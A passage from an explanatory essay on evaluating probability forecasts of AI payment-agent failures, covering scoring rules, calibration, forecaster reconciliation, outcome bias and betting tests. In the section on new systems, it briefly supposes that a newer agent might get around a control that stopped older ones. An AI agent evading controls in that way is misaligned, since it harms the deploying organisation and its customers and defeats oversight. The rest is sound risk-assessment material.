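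Höltgen goes further, arguing that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". We only have to decide which events we want the forecasts to be calibrated on, and choose a method likely to achieve that. The developer, which cares about its own releases, might use 5 per cent, while a regulator of payment agents might use 25 per cent. The two figures need not contradict each other.

This works well for the developer and the regulator, who both have many cases, but only one case matters to the bank, which is too few for calibration. Choosing a larger set does not determine the bank's probability either. Of the 12 payment agents, 3 failed. One method could have given each agent a 25 per cent chance of failing, while another could have given six of them 3 per cent and the other six 47 per cent. Both sets of forecasts add up to 3, so both methods are calibrated on the 12, but they could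 give the bank very different answers.

### Checking calibration in many groups

A vendor might offer the committee stronger evidence by showing that its forecasts are calibrated separately for each industry and each developer. The committee could then think that 3 per cent means the same for a bank as for a hospital. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that this reasoning assumes an answer to the reference class problem. Hu writes about fairness in risk scores for people, where many writers have said that calibration within racial groups makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone.

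In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a group of people a score of 8, meaning an 80 per cent chance of some outcome. The outcome occurs for 80 per cent of the white people in the group, and for the same share of the Black people, the 20-year-olds and the 35-year-olds, so the scores are calibrated by race and by age. But it occurs for 92.5 per cent of the men and only 67.5 per cent of the women. Emily, a white woman aged 20, is in the group. Her chance is 80 per cent if we compare her with the white people or the 20-year-olds, 67.5 per cent if we compare her with the women, and 70 per cent if we compare her with the white women aged 20. We can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if people of her race are the right class to compare her with.

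A forecaster that makes any errors cannot be calibrated within every group, because we can always define a group that consists only of the cases it got wrong. Hu also points out that to know that calibration within certain groups gives each score the right meaning, we need to know that those groups include the right class for each person. But if we had a general way to find that class, we could look up the frequency there and would not need the calibrated score.

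Hu's argument defeats the claim that group calibration determines what a score means for one person, but we can still use group calibration to check forecasts. If the vendor's forecasts for payment agents average 3 per cent and a quarter of those agents fail, something is wrong with the forecasts, even if "payment agents" is not the ideal class for this bank.

In 2018, Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed this use into a method called multicalibration. The user lists as many classes as seem relevant, including overlapping ones. Roth and Tolbert define a forecaster as multicalibrated if its average forecast is close to the actual failure rate in every class on the list. A program checks the classes one at a time. If the forecasts for payment agents are too low on average, it raises them all by the size of the gap. That may make the average wrong for another class, so the program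 keeps checking until every class is within a set tolerance. The process has to end because each correction makes the forecasts more accurate overall, and there is a limit to how accurate they can get.

The committee could list all three classes, developer, permissions and bank, rather than choose one. But each class needs enough cases for the committee to measure its failure rate, and two forecasters can both pass the test for every listed class and still disagree about many individual deployments.

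### Making two forecasters agree

The reconciliation procedure of Roth and colleagues uses that disagreement to find new classes to check. Suppose both of the bank's forecasters give probabilities for 1,000 other deployments with known outcomes, none of which was used to build either forecaster. The committee decides to count a gap of more than 5 percentage points as a disagreement, and to stop when the forecasters disagree on fewer than 5 per cent of the cases.

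1. Find the cases in dispute and divide them by which forecaster gave the higher number. Say there are 300. In 200 of them the first forecaster gave 4 per cent and the rival 28. In the other 100, the first forecaster's number was the higher one. The division matters because gaps in opposite directions could otherwise cancel out.
2. Count the failures in each group. Say that 30 of the 200 deployments failed, or 15 per cent. The rival was 13 points too high and the first forecaster 11 points too low. In general, if two averages are more than 5 points apart, at least one must be more than 2.5 points from the truth about the group.
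3. Correct the worst error, which is the one with the largest product of the group's share of cases and the squared gap. If that is the rival's error on the 200, subtract 13 points from each of its forecasts there.
4. Start again with the corrected forecasts. The two still differ on the 200 cases, by 15 per cent to 4, so a later round will add 11 points to the first forecaster's numbers. After that, both give 15 per cent.

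The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, with outcomes coded 1 or 0, so a lower score is better. Each correction reduces it by

(the group's share of all cases) × (the size of the correction)²

The rival's correction lowers the score by 0.2 × 0.13², or about 0.0034. The score cannot fall below zero, and every round lowers it by at least a minimum amount, so the large disagreements between the two forecasters must eventually end. Neither has reason to object, because both end up at least as accurate as they began.

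Roth and colleagues extend this to forecasters that anybody can challenge. A critic names a group of cases on which the forecaster seems to be wrong, and the procedure checks the claim against a fixed set of outcomes. If the group and the error are both large enough, the forecaster has to be corrected. Adding a little random noise to the checks lets the procedure reuse the same outcomes for a very large number of challenges without fitting the forecasts to chance patterns in them. An overseer could adopt this idea fairly directly, giving a supplier or an auditor a way to contest a forecast without depending on the vendor's goodwill.

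The amount of data needed depends heavily on how close an agreement we want, but not on how complicated the forecasters are or how much detail they use. Roth and colleagues say it would be the same if the description of each person recorded the position of every molecule in the body. Roth and Tolbert calculate that two reasonably accurate forecasters could agree to within 5 points on 95 per cent of cases after about 800 rounds and with about 34,000 outcomes. These figures leave out constant factors that could raise both considerably. An insurer or a hospital system may have that many outcomes, but the bank has 58.

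A tolerance of 5 points is also too coarse for rare failures, because forecasts of 3 and 8 per cent would count as agreeing. By the same formula, forecasts would need about 9.5 million outcomes to agree to within 1 point on 99 per cent of cases.

Even with unlimited data, the procedure guarantees only that the two forecasters will end up agreeing, not that they will be right. It stops when they agree, even if a third forecaster might still improve on them greatly. If both had given 3 per cent to everything, it would never have started. Such early agreement is a real possibility when two AI forecasters were trained on similar data.

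It also leaves open what to do about the few cases still in dispute. Roth and colleagues imagine that two models agree to within 1 point for 99 per cent of people, but not for someone called Kasey. The agreement about everyone else doesn't help Kasey. Roth and colleagues accept that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability, but answer that there cannot be many people in Kasey's position, so it is practical for an institution to treat them differently. It could send their cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever forecast is more favourable to the person.

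The bank's deployment could be a Kasey. The bank could then borrow the expert panel, but the benefit of the doubt would mean something different. The people at risk are the bank's customers and shareholders, and for them the cautious choice is to act on the higher forecast.

### When the system is new

All of these methods assume that the new case resembles the old ones in the relevant ways. Suppose the bank's agent runs on a model released last month, while the agents in the records ran on weaker models. The new agent may make fewer of the mistakes that caused the earlier failures. It may also do things the older agents could not, such as getting around a control that stopped them. The old failure rate could therefore be too high or too low for the new agent, and the records do not show which.

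Höltgen gives a mathematical reason to trust a good record. If a forecaster's average error over a population of cases is 20 points, then at most about 1 in 10 of the possible samples of 200 cases would show an error below 5 points. For samples of 500, at most about 1 in 250 would. So a good record on a large sample is unlikely to be luck, provided the sample is drawn fairly from a population that includes the next case. Deployments of last year's models don't meet this condition when the next case is a deployment of this year's model.

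The guarantee of Roth and colleagues has the same limit. They assume that the data come from the population of interest, and note that if they don't, there may be "many such people" as Kasey. If no earlier agent ran on the new model, two forecasters could agree on every case in the records and disagree about every future deployment. Adding "runs on the new model" to the description would not help, because there are no recorded outcomes for agents that run on it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar objection to probabilities of human extinction from AI, for which there are no earlier cases.

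New models have replaced old ones before, so the committee can check how well the failure rate under each generation predicted the rate under the next. If the rate roughly halved three times and doubled once, the committee has some idea of how far to trust the latest figure. These model changes form another reference class. It has only four members, but it includes the kind of change the bank is worried about, which the 58 deployments by themselves do not.

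The committee can also work out how wrong the old rate would have to be to change its decision. Having an employee approve every payment cost 2,000 dollars, which was worthwhile if the risk was above 2 per cent. If the 25 per cent rate for earlier payment agents was about right, the new agent would have to be more than twelve times safer before the checks stopped being worthwhile. If the checks cost 10,000 dollars, it would only have to be two and a half times safer. A new model could plausibly be that much safer, but the committee has no record showing whether this one is.

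## What does a single outcome show about the forecast?

On day 91 the auditor will tell the committee whether there was a bad payment. The committee can then compare that one outcome with two forecasts. Statisticians make such comparisons with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number.

Two rules are especially common. For a single forecast p and an outcome y, coded 1 or 0 as before, the Brier score is

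(p − y)²

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Lower scores are better on both rules, and a forecaster who was certain and right scores 0.

### Why these formulas reward honest reports

Using the plain distance between p and y as the penalty would reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster believes a payment has a 3 per cent chance of being bad. If it reports 3 per cent, its expected penalty is 0.03 × 0.97 + 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.058. If it reports zero, its expected penalty falls to 0.03. Under this rule, forecasters do best by reporting every small risk as zero.

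Squaring the distance removes the incentive. If the forecaster's credence is q and it reports p, its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's report does not affect q(1 − q). The other part, (p − q)², is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the lowest expected score. A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend such rules because they encourage forecasters to be careful as well as honest. The log score is also strictly proper, and MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that infinitely many other rules are too.

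In this proof, q is whatever the forecaster believes. A forecaster who got 3 per cent from a month of testing has the same reason to report it as one who got it from a horoscope. So a proper score gives forecasters a reason to report their beliefs honestly, but a single score does not show whether those beliefs were well founded.

We need many forecasts to judge how good a forecaster is. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, restrict their theory to forecasters who report repeatedly, such as two meteorologists who give a probability of rain every day, and compare them over many days. They also see little reason to believe that forecasters try to get the best expected score. An AI system's reports will respond to a score only if its developer trains it on that score, or if somebody adjusts the system because money or reputation depends on the score.

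How payment depends on the score also matters. Suppose the bank promises its next contract to whichever forecaster scores better on this one deployment. The first forecaster has said 3 per cent, and the rival privately believes 30. If the rival reports 30, it wins only if there is a bad payment, so it thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of winning. If it reports 2 per cent instead, it wins if there is no bad payment, which it thinks is 70 per cent likely. The prize therefore rewards misreporting, even though the Brier score is proper. MacKay saw something similar in a football forecasting tournament at the University of York's mathematics department, where he protected his lead in the last few matches by submitting more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. A bonus for passing some threshold has the same problem, which payment in proportion to the score would avoid.

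### Scoring the bank's two forecasts

| Outcome | Brier, 3% forecast | Brier, 30% forecast | Log, 3% forecast | Log, 30% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad payment | 0.941 | 0.49 | 3.51 | 1.20 |
| No bad payment | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Under both rules, the forecast closer to the outcome gets the better score. We therefore knew before the deployment started that the rival's 30% would score better if there was a bad payment, and that the first forecaster's 3% would score better if there was not.

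A score means little by itself. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a post from the forecasting platform Metaculus, suggests comparing it with the score of a naive forecaster who always says 50 per cent, which is 0.25 on the Brier rule whatever happens. Both of the bank's forecasters would do worse than that after a bad payment and better after a clean run. The post also tries comparing a forecaster's score with the score it should have expected if its own probabilities were right. For the 3 per cent forecast, that is 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029. But the actual score can only be 0.0009 or 0.941, so a single event can never match the expected score. Even over many events, the comparison is easy to game, because the naive forecaster's score always matches its expected score of 0.25.

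A more useful question is how strongly the outcome favours one forecast over the other. For this we divide the probability that one forecaster gave to what happened by the probability that the other gave to it. The result is a likelihood ratio:

- If there is a bad payment, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.03 = 10 in favour of the rival.
- If there is none, it is 0.97 / 0.70 ≈ 1.4 in favour of the first forecaster.

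The difference between the two log scores is the logarithm of this ratio. For instance, the gap of 2.3 after a bad payment is ln(10).

The ratios are so unequal because both forecasters thought a clean run was more likely, so a clean run does little to separate them. Both thought a bad payment was unlikely, but the first forecaster gave it only a tenth of the probability that the second did, so a bad payment would count heavily against the first. About seven clean deployments, each with the same pair of forecasts, would cancel the evidence from one bad payment. The first forecaster can therefore expect to gain a little credit most of the time and occasionally lose a lot, even if its 3 per cent is exactly right.

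### How much the committee should change its mind

What the committee should believe afterwards also depends on how far it trusted each forecaster before. Suppose for simplicity that it is sure one of the two numbers is right. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after the outcome = odds before the outcome × likelihood ratio

If the committee trusted the two forecasters equally at first, a bad payment would make it 91 per cent confident in the rival's number, while a clean run would make it only 58 per cent confident in the first forecaster's. The committee's probability of a bad payment in a second deployment just like this one would rise from 16.5 per cent to about 28 per cent after a bad payment, but fall only to about 14 per cent after a clean run.

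If the first forecaster had an excellent record on similar events, the committee might have started at 20 to 1 in its favour. A bad payment would then reduce those odds to 2 to 1, and the committee should still think the 3 per cent forecast was more likely to be right. Two members who started with different degrees of trust can reasonably disagree about which forecaster to believe, but they should agree that the bad payment cut the first forecaster's odds by a factor of ten.

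The bad payment alone is not a good reason to reject the forecast of 3 per cent. A committee member with some statistical training might object, because statisticians often reject a hypothesis when the data had less than a 5 per cent chance under it. But this test would reject a correct forecast of 3 per cent three times in a hundred, and it does not compare the forecast with any alternative. If the rival forecast had been 4 per cent, the same bad payment would have favoured it by only 4 to 3.

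The choice of claim to test also matters. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, construct a measure of evidence that works even with one observation. Its average value is at most 1 if the claim under test is true, so a large value counts against the claim. If the committee tests the claim that the risk was no more than 3 per cent against the rival's forecast of 30 per cent, a bad payment gives a value of 10, the same as the likelihood ratio.

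A weaker claim is that 3 per cent was the better of the two forecasts. Under the Brier rule, this is true whenever the risk was below 16.5 per cent, the midpoint between them. A bad payment gives a value of only 0.30 / 0.165, or about 1.8, against this claim. So the loss would be fairly strong evidence that the risk was higher than 3 per cent, but only weak evidence that the committee should have preferred the rival's number.

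These comparisons require a rival forecaster who gave a number in advance. After a loss, we can always imagine a forecaster who would have said 99 per cent. The likelihood ratio would favour that forecaster over both real ones, but this is no reason to believe that the payment was nearly certain.

### The choice of score matters for rare events

The Brier and log scores both reward honesty, but they punish errors about small probabilities very differently. For example, a forecaster might believe a risk has a 1 per cent probability but report 0.1 per cent, making it look ten times smaller.

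On the Brier rule, the expected cost of the false report is (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081. Even an honest report has an expected score of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the false one makes the score less than 1 per cent worse. On the log rule, the expected cost is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999) ≈ 0.014

An honest report has an expected log score of about 0.056, so the false one makes it about a quarter worse.

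MacKay explains the difference by how steeply the expected score rises as the reported probability moves away from the true one. Under the Brier rule, an error of one percentage point raises the expected score by the same amount whatever the true probability. Under the log rule, a small error raises it more the closer the true probability q is to 0 or 1. The increase is proportional to 1 / (q(1 − q)), which makes it about 25 times as large at 1 per cent as at 50 per cent.

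The false report could be expensive for the bank. Suppose checks that cost 500 dollars would prevent a loss of 100,000 dollars. They are worth buying if the risk is above 0.5 per cent. A committee that is told the risk is 0.1 per cent will skip them, and if the risk is really 1 per cent, that decision costs the bank a net average of 500 dollars per deployment. Yet reporting 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent would barely change the expected Brier score.

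The Brier score also penalises exaggerating a risk much more than understating it. The expected penalty for reporting 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent is 0.0081, a hundred times the penalty for reporting 0.1 per cent. Under the log rule, the ratio is about five. A vendor paid by the Brier score therefore has little reason to find out whether a risk is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and good reason not to guess high.

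One disadvantage of the log score is that a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinitely bad score if it happens. MacKay thinks this is sometimes fair, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome also has nothing left to bet. The bank could reject forecasts of exactly 0 or 100 per cent.

MacKay also describes a proper score for rare disasters such as earthquakes. The forecaster scores 1 − p whatever happens, plus ln(p), which is negative, if the disaster occurs. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten reduces the first term by almost a tenth, but if the earthquake comes, the penalty from the second term is about 2.3 instead of about 13.8.

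Two proper scores can rank two wrong forecasts differently, as Henzi and Ziegel note. Suppose the bank's real risk was 14 per cent, the figure from the simple odds model. A forecast of 3 per cent then gets a better Brier score on average than one of 30 per cent, because it is 11 points away from the real risk rather than 16. But 30 per cent gets the better expected log score, 0.48 against 0.52, where lower is better. An overseer who chooses the score after seeing the results can therefore influence which forecast wins, so the file should record the choice alongside the settlement rule.

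### Outcome bias

The committee has so far given the outcome a definite weight as evidence, but people usually give outcomes more weight than they deserve. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to operate. The students read this case twice, well apart, once with the operation succeeding and once with the man dying.

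The decision and the information behind it were the same each time. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The students rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent of comparisons and the failed version higher in 9 per cent. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

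Twenty students is a small sample, and seeing both versions may have suggested to them that the outcome was supposed to matter. Baron and Hershey addressed the second problem in a later experiment with 111 students, none of whom saw both versions. A fellow student chose between an ordinary deck of cards and a "mystery" deck with an unknown share of red cards, and both students won 20 dollars if the card was red. In some versions the fellow student drew from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one.

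A black card suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, so switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one. The participants judged the opposite. After two wins, 13 of them became more willing to let the fellow student choose for them and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the original medical experiment with 692 people recruited online and again found that outcomes changed the ratings.

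Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes relevant. An outcome can be evidence of what the decision-maker knew or, like the black card, of the size of a risk we were unsure of. Neither applies in the bypass case, because the students knew that the risk was 8 per cent and that the physician had no further information. The bank does not know its risk, so a bad payment should count against the 3 per cent forecast. Any adjustment the committee makes beyond the factor of ten is bias. The committee could limit this bias by writing down beforehand how much each outcome would change its view of the forecast.

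### Grading only the disasters

Baron and Hershey also note that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well. This creates a different problem, because the outcome then determines which forecasts people grade.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the problem with a simulation. A computer drew 10,000 numbers, each made up of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. One forecaster knew the predictable part and used it correctly. Another, the "extremist", also knew it but added 2.5 to every forecast, a large exaggeration given that only about one number in twenty was above 1.64. Over all 10,000 cases, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Among only the cases above 1.64, the good forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16, so the extremist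 appeared to be better.

The same thing can happen with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of American economic growth and inflation between 1985 and 2011. The model that scored best over all quarters fell behind a simpler one on the most extreme tenth or so of quarters. On those quarters, all four models also seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than within the same quarter, which is hard to believe.

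The distortion is even simpler for yes-or-no events. Suppose 3 of 100 deployments fail. One forecaster gave each deployment a 3 per cent chance of failing, and an alarmist gave each 90 per cent. If an overseer grades only the three failures, the alarmist does better, with a Brier score of 0.01 against the other forecaster's 0.941. If the overseer grades all 100, the alarmist does worse, averaging 0.786 against 0.029.

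A milder version of the same mistake is to count failures more heavily because they matter more. If each failure counts w times, a forecaster with credence q gets the best expected score by reporting

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With a weight of 10, a forecaster who believes 3 per cent should report about 24 per cent. If the overseer ignores clean runs, the forecaster should report 100 per cent, whatever they believe.

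The bank can create this incentive even with only one deployment. If everyone knows that the committee will reopen the forecast only after a loss, a high probability carries no penalty when nothing goes wrong. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the temptation to exaggerate when nobody checks the forecast unless the disaster happens, in which case the forecaster looks wise.

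The penalties for missing a disaster can be severe. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. Someone who followed the case could reasonably conclude that it is safer to exaggerate the risk.

The effect is strongest when events are hard to predict. In the simulation, the good forecaster stayed ahead even on the extreme cases if the predictable part was large enough. A bank's payment agent probably involves less predictable events.

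Lerch and colleagues propose grading every case. An overseer who wants to study a smaller group can choose it by something known at the time of the forecast, such as all deployments with a forecast below 5 per cent, but not by what happened afterwards. The bank would therefore hold the same review on day 91 whether or not any money is missing. After a clean run, the review will produce little beyond a likelihood ratio of 1.4, but the forecasters will know in advance that a needlessly high probability would also have counted against them.

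## Can forecasts about different events be tested together?

A clean run at the bank would favour the first forecaster by only 1.4 to 1. But the same forecaster has probably given probabilities for many other events, such as rocket launches, court rulings and other companies' deployments. An overseer can test these forecasts as a group even if the events have nothing in common except the forecaster.

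The simplest way is to add up the stated probabilities and compare the total with the number of events that happen. Suppose the forecaster gave ten events a 3 per cent chance, ten a 10 per cent chance, ten a 40 per cent chance and ten a 70 per cent chance:

10 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.70 = 12.3

If the forecasts are sound, about 12 of the 40 events should happen. Provided the events do not influence one another, each forecast p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the count, so the standard deviation here is about 2.4. A count from 8 to 17 would be unremarkable. A count of 20 would be good evidence that some forecasts were too low, although it would not show which.

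Dawid points out that the events in this calculation can be of different types, and that the forecaster can know much more about some than about others. The calculation uses only forecasts and outcomes, so it doesn't matter whether the events had true probabilities.

### Four levels of calibration

A forecaster can pass this test too easily. Dawid describes four increasingly strict versions of it, using the example of a weather forecaster who announces a chance of rain every evening.

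A test of overall calibration compares the average forecast with the share of wet days over a long period. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every evening, in a town where it rains on half the days, would fail. But a forecaster there could pass by tossing a coin each evening and saying 90 per cent for heads and 10 per cent for tails, because those forecasts average 50 per cent.

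To test probability calibration, we look separately at the days that had the same forecast. The coin-tosser fails this test because only half of the 90 per cent days turn out wet. Probability calibration is what most people mean by calibration. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) compares many definitions and finds that several are equivalent to this one when the outcome is yes or no.

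Suppose the weather alternates strictly between wet and dry days. A forecaster who says 50 per cent every evening passes both tests without having noticed the pattern, but fails subset calibration. This test compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain on a set of days, such as every second day, that the tester picks without regard to the weather or to anything the forecaster knew. It rains on all of those days or on none of them, but the average forecast is still 50 per cent. A forecaster who always says 0 or 100 per cent and is always right passes this test.

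Real weather is less regular. Suppose it rains on 70 per cent of the days that follow a wet day and on 30 per cent of those that follow a dry one. If the tester looks only at every second day, about half of those days are wet, so the forecaster who always says 50 per cent now passes subset calibration as well. Information-based calibration lets the tester pick days using whatever the forecaster knew when making the forecast, but nothing more. Dawid's example is the Tuesdays that follow two wet days. It rains on more than half of such days, so the constant forecast fails.

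Dawid also explains why forecasters cannot object to these tests. Anyone who believes their own probabilities must be certain of passing all four in the long run, so a forecaster who fails has seen an outcome to which they gave zero probability.

For the bank, an information-based test might look only at payment agents whose developer had reported a fault in the previous month. But each extra condition leaves fewer cases to count. Resin and colleagues make the general point that stronger kinds of calibration are harder to check.

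### What passing every test would establish

If two forecasters use the same information and both pass the information-based test over an endless series of events, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero. Dawid proved this in 1982 and calls it asymptotic identification. Frequencies in groups of events therefore almost determine the probabilities of individual events, without any assumption that the events are alike.

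The committee wanted the true probability, but they cannot use this result to check whether 3 per cent is right, because the two forecasters have to agree only in the limit. Either could change any finite number of forecasts, including the one for the bank, and still pass. The result also depends on the order in which we list the events, and different orders can impose conflicting requirements.

The theorem also does not provide a way to compute the forecasts. No method can guarantee that its forecasts will pass whatever the outcomes are. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018) gives Dawid's argument for this. For any method, we can imagine a climate in which it rains after every forecast below 50 per cent and never after any other, so the method's forecasts would fail. Real weather does not react to forecasts like this, but a guarantee would have to cover this case too.

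Disagreement about the bank does not by itself show that either forecaster is bad, because the two may have different information. Suppose the first forecaster gives 3 per cent to each of ten deployments. A rival who has read the security reports might give 30 per cent to one of them and zero to the other nine, which also averages 3 per cent. Both could pass every test that is fair given what they know. But if the rival gives 30 per cent to every deployment that the first puts at 3 per cent, at least one of the two forecasters will eventually fail such a test.

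### Betting against the forecaster

An overseer who checks a hundred groups of events will probably find a few in which the count is off by chance. An overseer who checks the results every week, and stops when they look bad, can also be misled by chance. The betting test accounts for both problems.

A sceptic starts with one dollar of imaginary money and bets on each event at the forecaster's own odds. In the version that Vovk and colleagues use, each event multiplies the sceptic's capital by

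1 + λ(y − p)

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The sceptic chooses λ, the size and direction of the bet, before the outcome is known. A positive λ is a bet that the event is more likely than the forecast implies. The sceptic cannot go into debt, so λ can be at most 1/p.

If p is right, y averages p and the multiplier averages 1, whatever λ the sceptic picks. A sceptic who gets rich anyway has either been lucky or found a fault in the forecasts. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the forecasts are sound, the chance that the sceptic's capital ever reaches C times the starting stake is at most 1/C. Suppose many sceptics each start with one dollar and stop betting when they reach C dollars. Their average capital is still one dollar, so at most one in C of them can have reached C dollars.

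Suppose a forecaster gives a 3 per cent chance to each of ten different failures, such as a bad payment, a lost satellite and a collapsed merger. The sceptic suspects that such things happen 15 per cent of the time and sets λ at about 4.12. Each failure then multiplies the capital by 0.15/0.03 = 5, and each success by 0.85/0.97, or about 0.876. After two failures and eight successes, the sceptic has

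5² × 0.876⁸ ≈ 8.7 dollars

The table also shows a bolder sceptic, who bets as if the rate were 30 per cent.

| Failures in ten events | Capital, betting on 15% | Capital, betting on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 50 | 102 |

A sceptic who cannot decide between the two can put half the stake on each and end up with the average of the two results. In the same way, a sceptic can divide the dollar among a hundred groups of events and bet on each group separately. To run Dawid's test on Tuesdays that follow two wet days, the sceptic bets only on those days.

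Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, suggests judging the capital on a scale that the statistician Harold Jeffreys devised for a related purpose. Capital of more than 10 times the stake is strong evidence against the forecaster, more than about 32 times is very strong, and more than 100 times is decisive. On this scale, two failures in ten fall just short of strong evidence, and three are very strong evidence if the sceptic bet on 15 per cent.

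An ordinary statistical test would reject the forecast on weaker evidence. If 3 per cent is right, two or more failures in ten occur only about 3.5 per cent of the time, below the usual 5 per cent threshold. The sceptic's 8.7 dollars corresponds to a threshold of about 11 per cent. This result is weaker because the sceptic is free to stop at any time.

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) shows why the freedom to stop a test early is useful. For example, a weather forecaster plans to check a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary test at that point is invalid, because the data influenced the decision to stop. If the forecaster waits, a later bias in the opposite direction may cancel the first and hide the problem. With the betting test, the forecaster can check the capital daily and act as soon as it is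 high enough. In a simulation by Henzi and Ziegel, common tests designed to raise a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time did so up to 15 per cent of the time when the user could stop early.

Statisticians call the sceptic's multiplier an e-value, the same kind of measure that Henzi and Ziegel apply to a single outcome. A vendor may claim only that a risk is *at most* 3 per cent, which covers many possible forecasts. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes a test for such claims in which the sceptic plays a separate game against each possible forecast, and the smallest of the resulting capitals is the evidence against the claim.

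### The test as a definition of probability

Vovk proposes that the test also gives forecasts their meaning. On this "martingale interpretation", named after the mathematical term for capital in a fair game, someone who issues a series of probabilities is claiming that no sceptic will multiply their money many times by betting at those odds. Unlike de Finetti's view, this connects probabilities with what happens, and it does not need von Mises's infinite series of similar trials.

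In practice, this interpretation requires someone to record every outcome according to rules set in advance. A vendor that can drop embarrassing cases can prevent any sceptic from profiting by betting against its forecasts.

The betting test also settles disagreements between forecasters. Vovk proves a version of what is known as Jeffreys's law, under which two forecasters who keep disagreeing cannot both survive. The sceptic bets against each of them separately, using as an alternative forecast a kind of average of the two. The geometric mean of the two capitals (the square root of their product) then grows at every event on which the forecasters disagree, whatever the outcome. For forecasts p and q, it grows by a factor of

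1 / (√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

For forecasts of 3 and 30 per cent, the factor is about 1.088. After 36 such events the geometric mean passes 20, so the sceptic must have at least 20 dollars against at least one forecaster. The committee cannot get 36 outcomes from its own deployment. But if the forecasters disagree as sharply about other companies' deployments, 36 outcomes there will give the committee a strong reason to distrust at least one of them.

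### What one event can discredit

The betting test works even on a single event. A sceptic who stakes everything on failure sets λ to 1/p, the largest bet allowed, and ends up with 1/p dollars if the failure occurs. That is a 33-fold return against a forecast of 3 per cent and a 1,000-fold return against 0.1 per cent. However the sceptic bets, one failure can be decisive on Jeffreys's scale only against forecasts below 1 per cent.

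Even the 33-fold return overstates what the bank is likely to learn. The sceptic gets that return only by betting beforehand as if failure were certain, and loses everything if the 90 days pass without a bad payment. Someone who believed the rival's probability of 30 per cent would have bet less and made ten dollars.

A clean run is even weaker evidence. If the sceptic bets one dollar that nothing will go wrong, she gets back at most 1/0.97 dollars, a profit of about three cents, so no single clean run can show that 3 per cent was too high.

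### How many events rare risks need

One failure can easily discredit a low probability, but failures are rare. Suppose a vendor claims a 0.1 per cent risk for each of a long series of events, and the real risk is 1 per cent. A sceptic who guesses the correct rate multiplies their capital by 10 at each failure and by about 0.991 at each success. The logarithm of the capital grows by about 0.014 per event on average, which is also the expected penalty for this false report under the log score. To turn 1 dollar into 20, the logarithm must grow by ln(20), or about 3.0, which takes about 213 events on average. But there is about a 12 per cent chance that none of the first 213 events fails, which would leave the sceptic with about 15 cents and the vendor with an apparently excellent record.

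By comparison, if the real risk is 30 per cent and the forecasts are 3 per cent, the sceptic needs only about seven events.

Supporting a low probability takes much longer than discrediting it. To show that a risk is below 0.1 per cent, a sceptic can bet against anyone who says it is 0.1 per cent or more, staking everything on success each time. Each success multiplies the capital by 1/0.999, so turning 1 dollar into 20 takes 2,995 events without a failure. This agrees with the standard rule that after n trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives upper limits on the failure rate of 13.9 per cent after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8 per cent after 50.

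A realistic test has to allow for some failures, so it needs even more cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for how many randomly chosen cases are needed. If the real failure rate is 0.05 per cent, showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 7,700 cases.

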